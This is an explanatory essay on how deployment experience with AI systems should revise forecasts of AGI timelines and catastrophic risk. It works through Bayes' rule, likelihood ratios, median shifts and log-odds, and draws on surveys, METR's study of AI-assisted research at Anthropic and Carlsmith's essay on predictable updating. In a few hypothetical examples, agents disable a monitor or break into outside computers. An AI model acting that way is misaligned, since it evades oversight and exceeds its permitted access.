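# How deployment experience should revise AI timelines and risk expectations

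## What is being forecast, and what counts as deployment experience?

AI forecasters mostly produce two kinds of forecast. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined milestone, such as doing office work as well as human professionals. A risk estimate is the probability, within a stated period or under a stated condition, that AI causes a defined harm, such as a disaster that kills a large part of humanity. For a long time, forecasters had little to build on except theory, trends in computing power and laboratory tests. Then chatbots came into wide use, followed by coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision.

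Deployment experience is what people observe when AI systems do real work of this sort, whether inside or outside the company that developed them. It is relevant to both numbers, and Bayes' rule, the formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, applies to each separately. The same observation can be a reason to expect an earlier date and a lower risk, or a later date and a higher risk.

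### Dates

Most people see a timeline forecast as a single year, which leaves out most of the forecast, including the definition of the event. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) draws on a survey from April and May 2026, in which the Institute gave its standing panel of AI experts a two-part definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). First, the system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, able to outperform the 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Second, running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

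The panelists then estimated how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, and in which year that would happen if it does. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming AGI does arrive this century, the typical expert gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

The "if" is easy to overlook. Multiplying the two median answers gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though this is rough because the two medians may come from different people. Without the condition, the probability of AGI reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065, so a headline of "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what the panel believes.

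The wording of the milestone matters as much. A system that outperformed every professional would not meet the panel's definition if its developer had not yet sold it, or if it cost ten times as much as a person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the researchers checked, separates three stages: the first existence of a capability, its operational deployment, and the start of measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The review discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. According to the blog Planned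 Obsolescence, even for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median time until it arrives.

Some forecasters avoid the word AGI and ask about narrower milestones inside a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses two of them:

- Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which the company would sooner lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put it.
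- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes later. By the definition that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give, the company would by then sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.

The two milestones differ mostly in "research taste", which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes as skill in setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. A company could have an AC and still need people to decide what is worth building. It could also reach either milestone months before the public saw the system, so an AC date and the expert panel's AGI date are forecasts of very different events.

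In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecast dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slowed the industry down and SAR came five years late, that delay alone would not make the forecast wrong.

### Risks

A risk estimate means very little without a period, because two people who quote 10% and 40% may hold the same view but be describing different periods. If the chance of some catastrophe is a constant 1% a year, the total chance is just under 10% over ten years and about 40% over fifty.

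A forecast of an AGI catastrophe by a given date depends on both how likely AGI is to arrive by then and how dangerous it would be if it did. A forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2039, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does arrive. Her estimate for an AGI catastrophe by that date is therefore 2%. If coding agents improve much more than she expected and she doubles her chance of arrival to 40%, the estimate rises to 4%, even though she thinks AGI is no more dangerous than before. If good news about safeguards then leads her to halve the conditional risk to 5%, the estimate returns to 2%, and someone who follows only that figure will miss both revisions.

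A forecast also needs to define the harm. In November 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was "very worried" that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects some of the replies. In one, an OpenAI employee said that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean something closer to a gradual loss of influence. Lifland had given a period but no probability, and readers could not agree on which event he meant, so it would be hard to score his statement later or to measure how much he had revised it.

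Sarma and colleagues point out that AI systems well short of AGI might still do serious damage in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion. Estimates of these risks can therefore rise even if the forecast date for AGI stays the same.

### Four sources of evidence

Deployment experience includes use of an AI system inside the developer's company and use by the public. Benchmarks and pre-release tests also supply evidence about AI systems, but they are not deployment experience.

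A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are useful because they let anyone compare this year's model with last year's on the same problems. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its August 2026 forecasting model, the AI Futures Project put the current ECI at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps an internal version called AECI.

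The other measure forecasters use is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR estimates from software tasks. It is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success in METR's evaluation of December 2025. At 80% success, the longest horizon of any model was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026, according to the baseline that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel.

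Benchmarks become less useful over time, though. Leading ones often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, and test questions leak into training data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A model's time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, 50% horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies. If that is even roughly right, a model has no single time horizon, and the figure for ordinary company work is the shortest of the three.

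Before a launch, the developer or an outside group tests whether the model can do particular dangerous things, such as breaking into a network or helping with a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have frameworks that call for stronger protections when a model has dangerous capabilities. Testers can find an ability that no customer has yet used, in time to stop a release. They learn much less about how often real users will attempt something dangerous, or what happens when a system acts millions of times and has to deal with other people's software and mistakes. They may also fail to draw out a dangerous ability that the model has. Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory evaluation can settle whether a system has the broad, real-world capabilities that cause the most concern.

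Use inside the developer's own company gives the earliest view of how AI performs in real work. It is usually measured by uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a team's work, so at 2x a job takes half the time. The fullest outside study of such use so far is METR's 11-week investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model told METR in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet METR estimated that the company's overall progress was only about twice as fast as its historical rate. Some of that gap may exist because staff overestimate their own productivity. Some of it could be real, because a researcher who writes code 12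 times faster still has to wait for computers to run the experiments.

The doubling rests largely on AECI scores, which grew at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate after October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It is therefore a benchmark result about internal models, and only the polls and interviews are evidence from use. The two kinds of evidence support each other, but they can be wrong for different reasons. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training.

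Access to a company's internal models can considerably change one's view of AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that one could argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders depend on the developer for this kind of evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations anyway. People who build AI for a living are also not typical users of it, so how much a model helps them is weak evidence of how much it would help a hospital or a tax office.

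Public use shows whether people will pay for a system, where it fails in messy conditions, and which accidents happen once exposure (the number of runs, miles or user-years over which one counts harms) grows large. Revenue is the easiest part to track. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers, so it is a rough guide to capability.

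Slow uptake is just as hard to interpret. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector lagged the first adoption by two to four decades, and electricity itself was not the cause of the delay. Software can spread faster, and Sarma and colleagues contrast the factories with ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users within two months of its launch. Even so, a disappointing year of AI use in offices might reflect a weak model, or procurement rules and old habits, and evidence from public use alone will often not show which. That evidence also comes late, since the public cannot use a model until its developer releases it.

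### Who makes the forecasts

Expert panels survey AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, who know the field well but, like everyone else, have no track record on AGI. Superforecasters are generalists with unusually accurate records on shorter-range questions. Those surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2047 for AGI, on the same condition as the experts. Model-builders such as the AI Futures Project write equations for the growth of computing power, research labour and software efficiency. They estimate some parameters from data, guess the rest, and then adjust the output by judgment. Open platforms such as Metaculus pool predictions from anyone who joins. The Metaculus median was about 2033 in early 2026, on criteria less demanding than many definitions of AGI. Company leaders see unreleased models before anyone else and tend to name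 the earliest dates (2027 or 2028 for the boldest at the end of 2025), but they also have products to sell and capital to raise.

### "More cautious" and "more optimistic"

In January 2026 a Romanian news site ran a story whose headline translates as "The AI expert who made a bleak forecast about humanity's future has changed his mind". According to the story, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), the expert, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, and his co-authors had moved their forecast for when AI would code autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s. The new forecast did not estimate when AI might destroy humanity. Readers could easily have concluded that Kokotajlo had become less worried, but the revision gave them no grounds to think so.

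Everyday words make this mistake easy. A forecaster described as "more cautious" may expect AI later or think it more dangerous, and "more optimistic" is ambiguous in the same way.

| | Risk estimate moves up | Risk estimate moves down |
|---|---|---|
| **Date moves earlier** | Lifland, in November 2026, brings his SAR median forward from about 2030 to 2027 and is very worried about loss of control. | A forecaster sees agents finish longer jobs than she expected, and sees monitors catch nearly all of their harmful actions. |
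| **Date moves later** | A forecaster sees agents fail at routine office work, but also sees them break into outside computers while trying. | A forecaster sees agents lose the thread of long projects, and reasons that criminals will get little out of them either. |

Only Lifland's cell describes a real person, and his worry is used in place of a number he did not give. Each of the two phrases fits three of the four cells, and both fit Lifland's cell and the one diagonally opposite.

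People with earlier AI timelines are not consistently more or less optimistic about its effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the groups with earlier timelines were more optimistic. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. The shares expecting a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years were 69.8%, 57.5% and 42.0%, respectively. But Lifland, whose timelines are far earlier than any of these groups', is among the most alarmed people in the field. A positive overall expectation is also not a risk estimate, since someone can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still put the chance of disaster at one in twenty.

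## How far should new experience move a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a leading AI company will reach Automated Coder (AC) by the end of 2028. She then learns that the company's agents have finished, without help, a software project that would have taken a skilled engineer a month. How far she should move her estimate depends on how probable this news was if the company is going to reach AC by then, and how probable it was if the company isn't.

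The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the news was in the one case than in the other. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1/9, and 20% is odds of 1/4. Going from 10% to 20% therefore requires a likelihood ratio of 1/4 ÷ 1/9, or 2.25. If she would have given the news a 45% chance in a world on course for AC by 2028 and a 20% chance otherwise, she should raise her estimate from 10% to 20%.

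| Estimate before | After a ratio of 1.06 | After a ratio of 2.25 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 9% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 20% | 53% |
| 50% | 51% | 69% | 91% |

The formula can also be used backwards to check other people's revisions. Someone who raises her estimate for AC by 2028 from 10% to 60% after a product launch has multiplied her odds by 13.5. That makes sense only if she thought the launch was 13.5 times more likely if AC would arrive by 2028 than if it wouldn't.

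To update a whole timeline forecast, she applies the same idea to each period. Suppose she had given AC a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, a 40% chance from 2029 to 2035, and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. Suppose also that she thought the probability of the news was 45%, 30% and 12% in those three cases. She multiplies each period's chance by the probability of the news in that case, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives about 20%, 53% and 27%. Her median moves from the end of 2035 to roughly the end of 2032.

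A risk estimate needs its own likelihood ratio. The agents might be just as likely to finish the project whether or not the company would lose control of an AC, and then their finishing it would be no evidence about that risk. If they had disabled a monitor while working on it, that could change the risk estimate a lot but barely change the forecast date.

Likelihood ratios from several observations multiply only if each observation adds something that the earlier ones had not already made probable. Two independent pieces of news, each with a ratio of 2.25, would raise her forecast from 10% to 36%. Ten companies praising the same coding model are much weaker evidence than ten independent pieces of news, because after the first few she should expect the rest to be pleased too.

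### Expected news is weak news

Now suppose she had thought the agents would very probably manage the month-long project either way, with a 90% chance if AC is coming by 2028 and an 85% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.06, so their success should raise her estimate from 10% to 10.5%. Watching them do it may teach her details that a written summary would have left out, and those details count as evidence, but she shouldn't raise her estimate further just because the experience was vivid or upsetting.

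She would have learned more if the agents had failed. Failure had a 10% chance if AC was close and a 15% chance if it wasn't, so her estimate would have dropped to 6.9%. But a year of poor results in ordinary office work should barely change her forecast date if she was nearly sure that this year's agents would do badly at it whether or not AC was close.

Before asking how impressive or alarming a piece of deployment experience is, a forecaster has to ask how much of it she had already expected.

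### Today's estimate is the average of tomorrow's

Before the project ended, the forecaster could not know whether her estimate would go up or down, but she could work out where it would end up on average. Call the hypothesis H and the observation E. Either E happens or it does not, so the probability of H splits into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability that both H and E are true is the probability of E times the probability of H given E. The same step for the other part gives:

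P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the estimates she might hold afterwards, each weighted by the chance that she will hold it. In the example, the agents had an 85.5% chance of success overall, so she had an 85.5% chance of moving to 10.5% and a 14.5% chance of moving to 6.9%. The weighted average is 10%, her starting estimate. More possible outcomes would only add terms to the average. The result assumes that she will revise by Bayes' rule, and will not forget evidence or panic.

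Joe Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) shows how this limits the changes a person should expect in her own opinions. She should think it at most 50% likely that her probability for something will ever double, and at most 10% likely that it will ever grow tenfold. In general, the chance she gives to it ever growing x-fold should be at most 1/x.

To see why, it helps to picture a forecaster at 5% who freezes her estimate if it ever reaches 10%. Her final estimate still has to average 5%. If she had a 60% chance of reaching 10%, the average would be at least 6%, because those cases alone would contribute 6 points and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero.

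The limit applies to dates as well as risks. The median answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A person who holds that view may well raise her estimate to 40% one day, but she should not expect that rise to be more likely than not.

A forecaster who starts with a very low probability should think a large proportional increase unlikely. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Thorstad later called that estimate too generous, and he doubts that such estimates make good sense. Someone with that estimate should give at most a one in 10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

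### Carlsmith's case for worrying early

Carlsmith noticed that each time a much better model such as GPT-4 came out, many people tried it and became much more worried about an AI catastrophe. This could be reasonable for those who had not expected AI to improve so fast. But he thinks anyone can now predict much better AI, and that people who do predict it should already be as worried as they would be after trying it.

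His example concerns GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose someone is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the probability of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. She cannot consistently say 10% now and wait for the release, because the "scary smart" case alone contributes 40 percentage points.

Carlsmith suspects that many people never do this sum, or do it with numbers that distance has softened. Asked about a scary-smart GPT-6 that is years away, the same person might guess 20% instead of 50%, and arrive at 18% overall. She would then agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, on the condition that the sale only goes through if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. By her present lights the ticket would be worth $20. When the model arrives and she finds herself at 50%, she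 has to hand over for $30 something she now values at $50. (Collecting on such a bet would be awkward, as he admits.)

People who are waiting for a respectable signal before raising their estimate of a risk should already account for the chance that the signal will come. Suppose someone puts the risk below one in a thousand and says she will stay there until the case for concern passes peer review at a journal like *Nature*. If she gives such a paper a 10% chance of appearing, and would go above 1% when it did, her estimate should already be above one in a thousand, because 10% of 1% is one in a thousand.

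He says he made this mistake himself. His 2021 report put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together, these estimates implied that if he were facing such systems, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. When he thought about it, he expected to be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

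### Gut feeling and abstraction

Carlsmith argues that a careful person might hold numbers like these because explicit beliefs and gut feelings often differ when the subject is abstract. A young man going off to war might have agreed, if asked, that the trenches would be horrible and that some of his friends would die, but seeing it would still shock him. Likewise, everyone knows that they will die, yet a doctor's scan can make it feel like new information.

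He noticed the same thing in his own reactions to AI. In 2023, researchers put 25 AI agents into a small simulated town, where the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. When he opened the paper, he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. But he would already have given a very high probability to somebody building such a thing, and a friend had told him months earlier that it was coming, so the paper surprised him only at a gut level. He argues that people who react this way probably already had information that their gut expectations didn't reflect.

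One objection is that a later gut reaction may be mistaken. A person with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise it today for that reason. Carlsmith accepts this. He says that whether to trust the later reaction is a judgment call, and he mostly sides with his future self, who will have seen many more of the facts. He thinks it should count equally if he finds a very advanced system less frightening than he had expected.

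The arithmetic supports only part of his conclusion. It can show that a low estimate today is inconsistent with expecting to be frightened tomorrow, but not which of the two is mistaken. That depends on whether the fright would come from learning something, such as how the system behaves when nobody is checking, or only from how real it felt. A forecaster could tell much more easily if she wrote down before a release what she expected the model to do and what she would conclude if it did.

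Carlsmith notes limits to this reasoning. People do not have a complete probability distribution over their future opinions. A person pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10^50 and a second later say one in 10^40, and it would be silly to accuse her of a ten-billion-fold revision. People may also hold only some of the evidence in mind at a time, so their worry varies from day to day. And if an earlier estimate was far too low, the right response is to say "oops" and move to the better one, because staying close to the old number to look consistent only prolongs the mistake.

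### When the direction is predictable

Under the averaging rule, a sensible forecaster can know which way her next revision will probably go, because a large chance of a small rise can balance a small chance of a large fall. Carlsmith and Lewis both reject the general rule that she should never know the direction. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known AI pessimists, has described steady movement in one direction as a sign of poor reasoning.

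For example, the 42% estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32. Weighted by probability, the rise and the fall are each 6.4 points, so they cancel out. The person can be fairly sure that she will become more worried and still have no reason to raise her estimate above 42% today.

Carlsmith takes another example from the researcher Katja Grace. People in a boat are heading down a river, with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so after one mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%, although they will think throughout that they will probably survive.

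Some views about AI have the same structure as the river case. A person may think that AGI will probably arrive by 2070 and that it would carry a small risk of catastrophe that nobody can rule out in advance. She should expect to become more worried as systems improve without a slump in AI, because her probability of arrival rises while her conditional risk stays the same. That unchanged conditional risk limits how far her worry can rise. She should then expect to become less worried once AGI has arrived and turned out safe. In the river case the rise is two points, so a passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50% needs further evidence about the size of the waterfall. The example also assumes that nobody can hear the waterfall early, whereas Carlsmith expects at least some advance clues about the size of the danger from AI.

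With a constant yearly hazard, by contrast, the forecast falls after each year without a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in each year from 2027 to 2050, if it has not already happened. At the start of 2027, her probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2050 is 21.4%. It falls to 20.6% after one quiet year and 13.1% after ten. Each January, she sees a 99% chance that her estimate will be lower a year later and a 1% chance that it will have risen to 100% because a catastrophe has happened.

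She is no more reassured about AI than before. She still gives each remaining year the same 1% chance, but there are fewer years left. Whether the years without incident also suggest that the true rate is below 1% is a separate question.

The same mechanism affects forecast dates. If AC had a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date would always be about thirteen and a half years away. Each year without AC would move that date a year later, even though the forecaster had learned nothing new about the technology. This effect alone may explain some of the later dates people announce.

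Lewis argues that forecasts often move in a predictable direction, even without a deadline. In January 2022, Emmanuel Macron was about a 60% favourite to win re-election as French president. Someone who agreed should have expected the next relevant piece of news to favour him, because she thought he would probably win. Good news might raise her forecast to 63%, and bad news, being more of a surprise, might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average of her possible new forecasts is still 60%. She should therefore expect a run of small rises most of the time, but this would not have justified moving to 100% in advance.

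When the consensus moves towards someone's forecast, that is little evidence that the forecast was better. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is at 90% and well calibrated, as nine of the ten events happen. A rival who says 99% every time will see the consensus move her way on nine questions, and may look as if she was ahead of everyone. Yet because of the one she missed, she scores worse than the consensus under any proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest probabilities. The same caution applies to people with early AI timelines who see others move towards their view. Calibration, which is whether events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, would distinguish them from overconfident forecasters, but measuring it takes many resolved questions, and nobody has those for AGI.

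### Learning a slow trend

So far the forecaster has known how probable each observation was under each hypothesis. In practice she is also learning how fast AI improves, and her first estimate of the trend may be wrong. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Basil Halperin used evidence from macroeconomics to object that rational learning about a slow-moving process can be slow and can produce years of revisions in the same direction.

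*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) examines forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US government debt. From 1981 to 2019, professional forecasters in a quarterly survey overestimated the rate a year ahead by an average of 0.7 percentage points. They also revised too little. For each point they raised or lowered their forecast for three quarters ahead, the rate ended up, on average, about 0.6 points beyond the new forecast in the same direction. Economists have traditionally read such patterns as a failure to use the available information.

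Farmer and his co-authors propose that the forecasters were reasoning well but did not know how the world worked. They built simulated forecasters who model the interest rate as the sum of a permanent part, which wanders, and a temporary part, which fades. The simulated forecasters do not know how quickly the temporary part fades or how much of each shock is permanent. They start in 1951 believing that most movements in interest rates are temporary, which was reasonable after a long history of stable rates under the gold and silver standards. Every quarter they update their beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the real data. Their forecasts go wrong in much the same ways as the professionals' forecasts.

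The economists also ran 500 simulated histories of about 70 years each, in which the true trend was known. Simulated forecasters who initially underestimated the persistence of changes revised too little, as the real ones had, while those who overestimated it overreacted. The pattern largely disappeared when their starting beliefs were centred on the truth. The forecasters learned extremely slowly, because movements from one quarter to the next contain little information about the long run and two different explanations of a persistent change can fit the same data. After almost 70 years, those who had started too low were still well below the truth.

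AI forecasts show some of the same pattern. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" model used the computing power AGI might need to estimate when it would arrive. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that new calculations moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and that even 2043 now seems late. It cites a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that Cotra and Tom Davidson, the author of a related model, had both underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote on 5 March that her 14 January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

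Results like those of Farmer and colleagues show that a string of misses on the same side is not enough to show that a forecaster is irrational. The standard tests of rationality assume that she knew the true trend all along, which nobody did. Starting with no opinion about the trend would not have helped much, since simulated forecasters with completely flat starting beliefs made errors of about the same size.

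But this proves only that an innocent explanation can exist. The economists searched for starting beliefs that would reproduce the known errors, then argued that those beliefs were reasonable for 1951. Since stubbornness produces a similar record of errors, an AI forecaster who wants the same defence would have to show that her starting beliefs were reasonable and that she corrected her trend as the data came in.

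The defence also covers only past revisions. At every point, the simulated forecasters had already used everything they knew, so they expected their future errors to show no pattern. A forecaster who says "I keep having to bring my date forward, and I expect to do it again next year" does expect a pattern. If she expects her probability of AGI by 2035 to be higher on average next year, she should raise it now. Slow learning also doesn't excuse the reaction Carlsmith describes, in which people become far more worried when a model arrives exactly on the expected trend.

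Some things about AI are also probably faster to learn than interest rates. Farmer and colleagues note that people learn quickly when a pattern repeats often or when disturbances soon fade. Every major model brings new benchmark scores, so a forecaster who is wrong about their growth rate can probably find out within a few years. It may take much longer to learn whether the growth will continue, or how much scores must rise before a company could do without its engineers. A better estimate of that growth is a reason to change the forecast date for AGI, but does not by itself justify raising the estimated risk from AGI once it arrives.

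Some forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. *a visualization of changing agi timelines* describes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland as having moved theirs later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Forecasts that started too late and were corrected slowly would only move earlier, so slow learning does not explain this pattern, though a single reversal does not indicate a mistake. If a forecaster updates rationally, an estimate of 20% can rise to 30% and return to 20% with a probability of up to 58%. Ten such round trips in a row should have less than a 0.5% chance. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, build statistical tests for excessive revision on a similar idea.

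## How is a change of forecast measured?

A revision is the difference between two forecasts of the same quantity made at different times. There are several ways to measure a revision, and they can lead to different conclusions about how large it was, or even whether it happened.

### The shift in a median

Forecasters usually measure a change in a timeline as the difference between the old and new median dates. In early 2026, for example, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, about a year and a half earlier. This measure is easy to understand, but it uses only one point from each distribution.

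Suppose a forecaster starts with the quartiles of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, which are 2039, 2050 and 2065. After a year in which coding agents do very well and most offices barely change, she moves to 2032, 2050 and 2090. Her median shift is zero, but she now gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2032 instead of by 2039. She also thinks a very late arrival is more likely, with a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2090 instead of after 2065.

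Comparing medians would mostly miss an adjustment that Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project made in August 2026. The group's model gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Both medians fall before 2030, but his probability that AC will not exist by January 2035 is about double the model's.

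Shifts in years are also hard to compare across milestones. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for machines that outperform humans at every task and 48 years earlier for full automation of labour. The second shift is almost four times as large in years, but both expected waits shrank by about 35%, the first from 38 years to 24 and the second from 142 to 93. Sarma and colleagues add that the framing of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, so a shift of that size is weak evidence of a changed forecast unless the wording was identical.

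A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by stating her probability for several fixed years, such as 2028, 2035 and 2050, each time she revises.

### The change in log-odds

Changes in a probability are easiest to state in percentage points, but the evidence needed to move a forecast by one point depends on the starting probability. Going from 50% to 51% takes a likelihood ratio of only 1.04, whereas going from 0.1% to 1.1% takes a ratio of about 11.

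Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and a change in log-odds is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that would justify it. A rise from 10% to 20% is a change of 0.81, and so is a rise from 50% to 69%, because both require a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Changes in log-odds also add up, so someone who goes up by 0.81 in March and down by 0.81 in June returns to her original forecast.

The change in log-odds is most useful for small risks, where percentage points make almost every revision look trivial, but it can exaggerate differences between probabilities that nobody can tell apart. Going from one in five million to one in 500,000 is a change of 2.3, the same as going from 1% to 9%, though few people could say what evidence would separate the first two numbers. The measure also can't be used when a forecast is 0%, because its log-odds are undefined.

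This measure also counts changes caused only by the passage of time. For the forecaster with a constant 1% yearly hazard, one quiet year produces a change of about −0.05 in her risk by 2050, but no change in her risk over the next ten years.

### The same people, asked twice

A survey's average forecast can also change because different people answer. Suppose 50 panelists say 2040 and 50 say 2060, for an average of 2050. A year later, 30 of those who said 2060 don't reply, and everyone else repeats their old answer. The average is now about 2046, although nobody has changed their mind.

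A matched panel includes only people who answered the same question both times, so differences in who answered can't affect the measured change. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. It asked again about nine months later and compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both surveys.

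Matching also shows how individuals moved. The experts' average rose by 0.2 levels, but participants moved in both directions. While 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level.

The Institute's headline said the panel had updated its "AI timelines", but the matched question was about AI's impact by 2040. Someone can expect AI to have more impact by then without expecting AGI sooner. The Institute gave no earlier answers to compare with the median AGI forecast of 2050.

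People who keep answering surveys may also differ from those who stop. A matched panel can show that people changed their forecasts, but not why. Because all 264 respondents had followed much the same news, their revisions are much weaker evidence than 264 independent judgments would be.

### Movement against uncertainty

Judging whether a series of revisions was reasonable normally requires knowing what evidence the forecaster saw and how strong it was. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021; earlier version 2019) offers a test that needs only the forecasts themselves. The idea is that someone who changes her mind a lot should, on average, become more certain in the process.

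They define two quantities for a forecaster whose probability is p:

movement = the sum of her squared revisions

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This follows from the averaging rule. If she revises from p to q, a little algebra gives:

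(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left-hand side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. Since q must equal p on average, the right-hand side averages zero, and so does its sum over any number of revisions.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The probability of two heads starts at 25%, so uncertainty starts at 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

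Suppose a forecaster goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each of her 20 revisions adds 0.1², or 0.01, so her movement is 0.20. Despite this movement, her uncertainty is 0.16 at the end, the same as at the start.

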